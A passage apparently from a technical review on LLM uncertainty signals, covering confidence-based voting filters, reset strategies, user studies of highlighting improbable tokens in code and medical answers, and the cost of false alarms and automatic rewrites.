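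Fu and colleagues compared the accuracy of different voting rules at equal budget by applying them to the same 512 finished attempts. Across 23 combinations of model and benchmark, ordinary voting averaged 83.0%. Keeping only the 10% of attempts whose lowest confidence was highest gave 84.4%, while keeping 10% based on confidence in the opening gave 81.9%. The benefit therefore depends on which attempts are discarded, and it is not reliable. In a set of 20 comparisons, the confidence filter raised accuracy in 12 and lowered it by up to 4.7 points in the other eight. The losses came from problems where the most confident attempts agreed on a wrong answer.

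The token savings depend less on confidence. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, the lenient version saved 56% of the tokens, but abandoning weak attempts alone saved only about 3%. The rest came from stopping once the answers agreed, which a system could do without token probabilities. In the strict version, abandoning weak attempts saved 30%, out of a total saving of 67%.

Khalid and colleagues compared ERGO with random resets and with a reset after every five parts, using Llama 3.1 8B and 50 questions per task. ERGO improved accuracy the most on all three tasks. On database queries, however, it gained 40 points with 96 resets, while the fixed schedule gained 26 with 44, which is more per reset. The results for software function calls are better evidence for the signal, because ERGO gained 12.5 points with 41 resets, while the fixed schedule gained 8.5 and random timing gained 4.5, both with more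 resets. But with 50 questions, ERGO's 4-point lead over the fixed schedule amounts to about two questions.

The retrieval studies compare their triggers with fixed intervals but not with the same number of searches at random points. Li, Tian and colleagues report that their method searched less often than the methods they compared it with, so extra searches can't explain its higher scores.

### Warnings for people

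Showing a warning leaves the decision to the reader. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested this with 30 programmers, who each had up to ten minutes to correct each of three flawed programs written by OpenAI's Codex. One program had no highlights, and another highlighted tokens with a probability below 0.694. The third highlighted tokens that at least four of six other programmers had changed when correcting the same code. The two kinds of highlighting covered almost the same amount of text:

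| | No highlights | Low token probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.28 minutes | 9.58 minutes | 8.61 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |

Highlighting improbable tokens brought no measurable benefit. Programmers were significantly faster when likely edits were highlighted than when improbable tokens were, but the differences in tests passed were not statistically significant. The highlights on improbable tokens often fell on correct code, such as the start of a function or a new variable name, where the model had several acceptable options. One participant called them "noise" and ignored them. Programmers left 73.9% of the improbable tokens unchanged when they were highlighted and 76.8% when they were not, so the highlights hardly affected what people edited.

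The comparison unfairly favored the likely edits because they came from people who had already corrected the same three programs. The result shows how useful a well-placed warning could be, but a real system would have to predict edits in code that no one has corrected yet.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people GPT-4o-mini's answers to eight difficult medical questions. Half the answers were wrong, and participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. For one group, the interface shaded each word a darker red the less probable it was. The shading made people more likely to agree with the model (73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for people who saw no uncertainty information), with no clear sign that the increase was limited to correct answers. Their accuracy was no better (64.8% compared with 65.7%), and they did not check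 the answers significantly more often.

Another group saw a diagram of the model's argument with a confidence figure for each step. The model had stated its confidence in words, so the figures did not come from token probabilities. These participants followed links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information. Some may have used the diagram as a substitute for checking.

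One possible reason for such effects is that people assume unmarked text is safe. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring uncertainty in parts of an answer, warns that a reader may assume someone has checked everything outside the highlights. Errors the model makes with high confidence remain unmarked, so highlights could make them more persuasive.

### What a false alarm costs

The cost of a false alarm depends on who or what handles it. In the earlier example based on Qwen3-30B's stories, there were about 50 false alarms and two true ones per 10,000 words. If an automatic check costs a tenth of a cent per alarm, handling all of them would cost about 5 cents. An editor who is paid $30 an hour and spends 30 seconds on each alarm would cost about $13.

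A silent recheck that rewrites text can introduce new errors. Compared with random cuts alone, REWIND corrected an average of 46 wrong answers per run on MATH500 but made 21 right ones wrong. That is about 34% of the wrong answers and 6% of the right ones, which gives a net gain when more than a quarter of the answers are wrong. At the same rates, rewriting every flagged passage in 10,000 words of a story would correct 0.7 errors and introduce about three. Rewriting may damage story passages less often than maths solutions, but a safer system would first compare the flagged passage with the earlier text and rewrite it only if the two conflicted.

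An interrupted reader loses time and may start ignoring warnings, as the programmer did, including the true ones. A silent check can reduce this problem by filtering the alarms before the reader sees them. If it dismissed 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the true ones, the editor would see about four warnings per 10,000 words instead of 52, and nearly two of them would be real errors.
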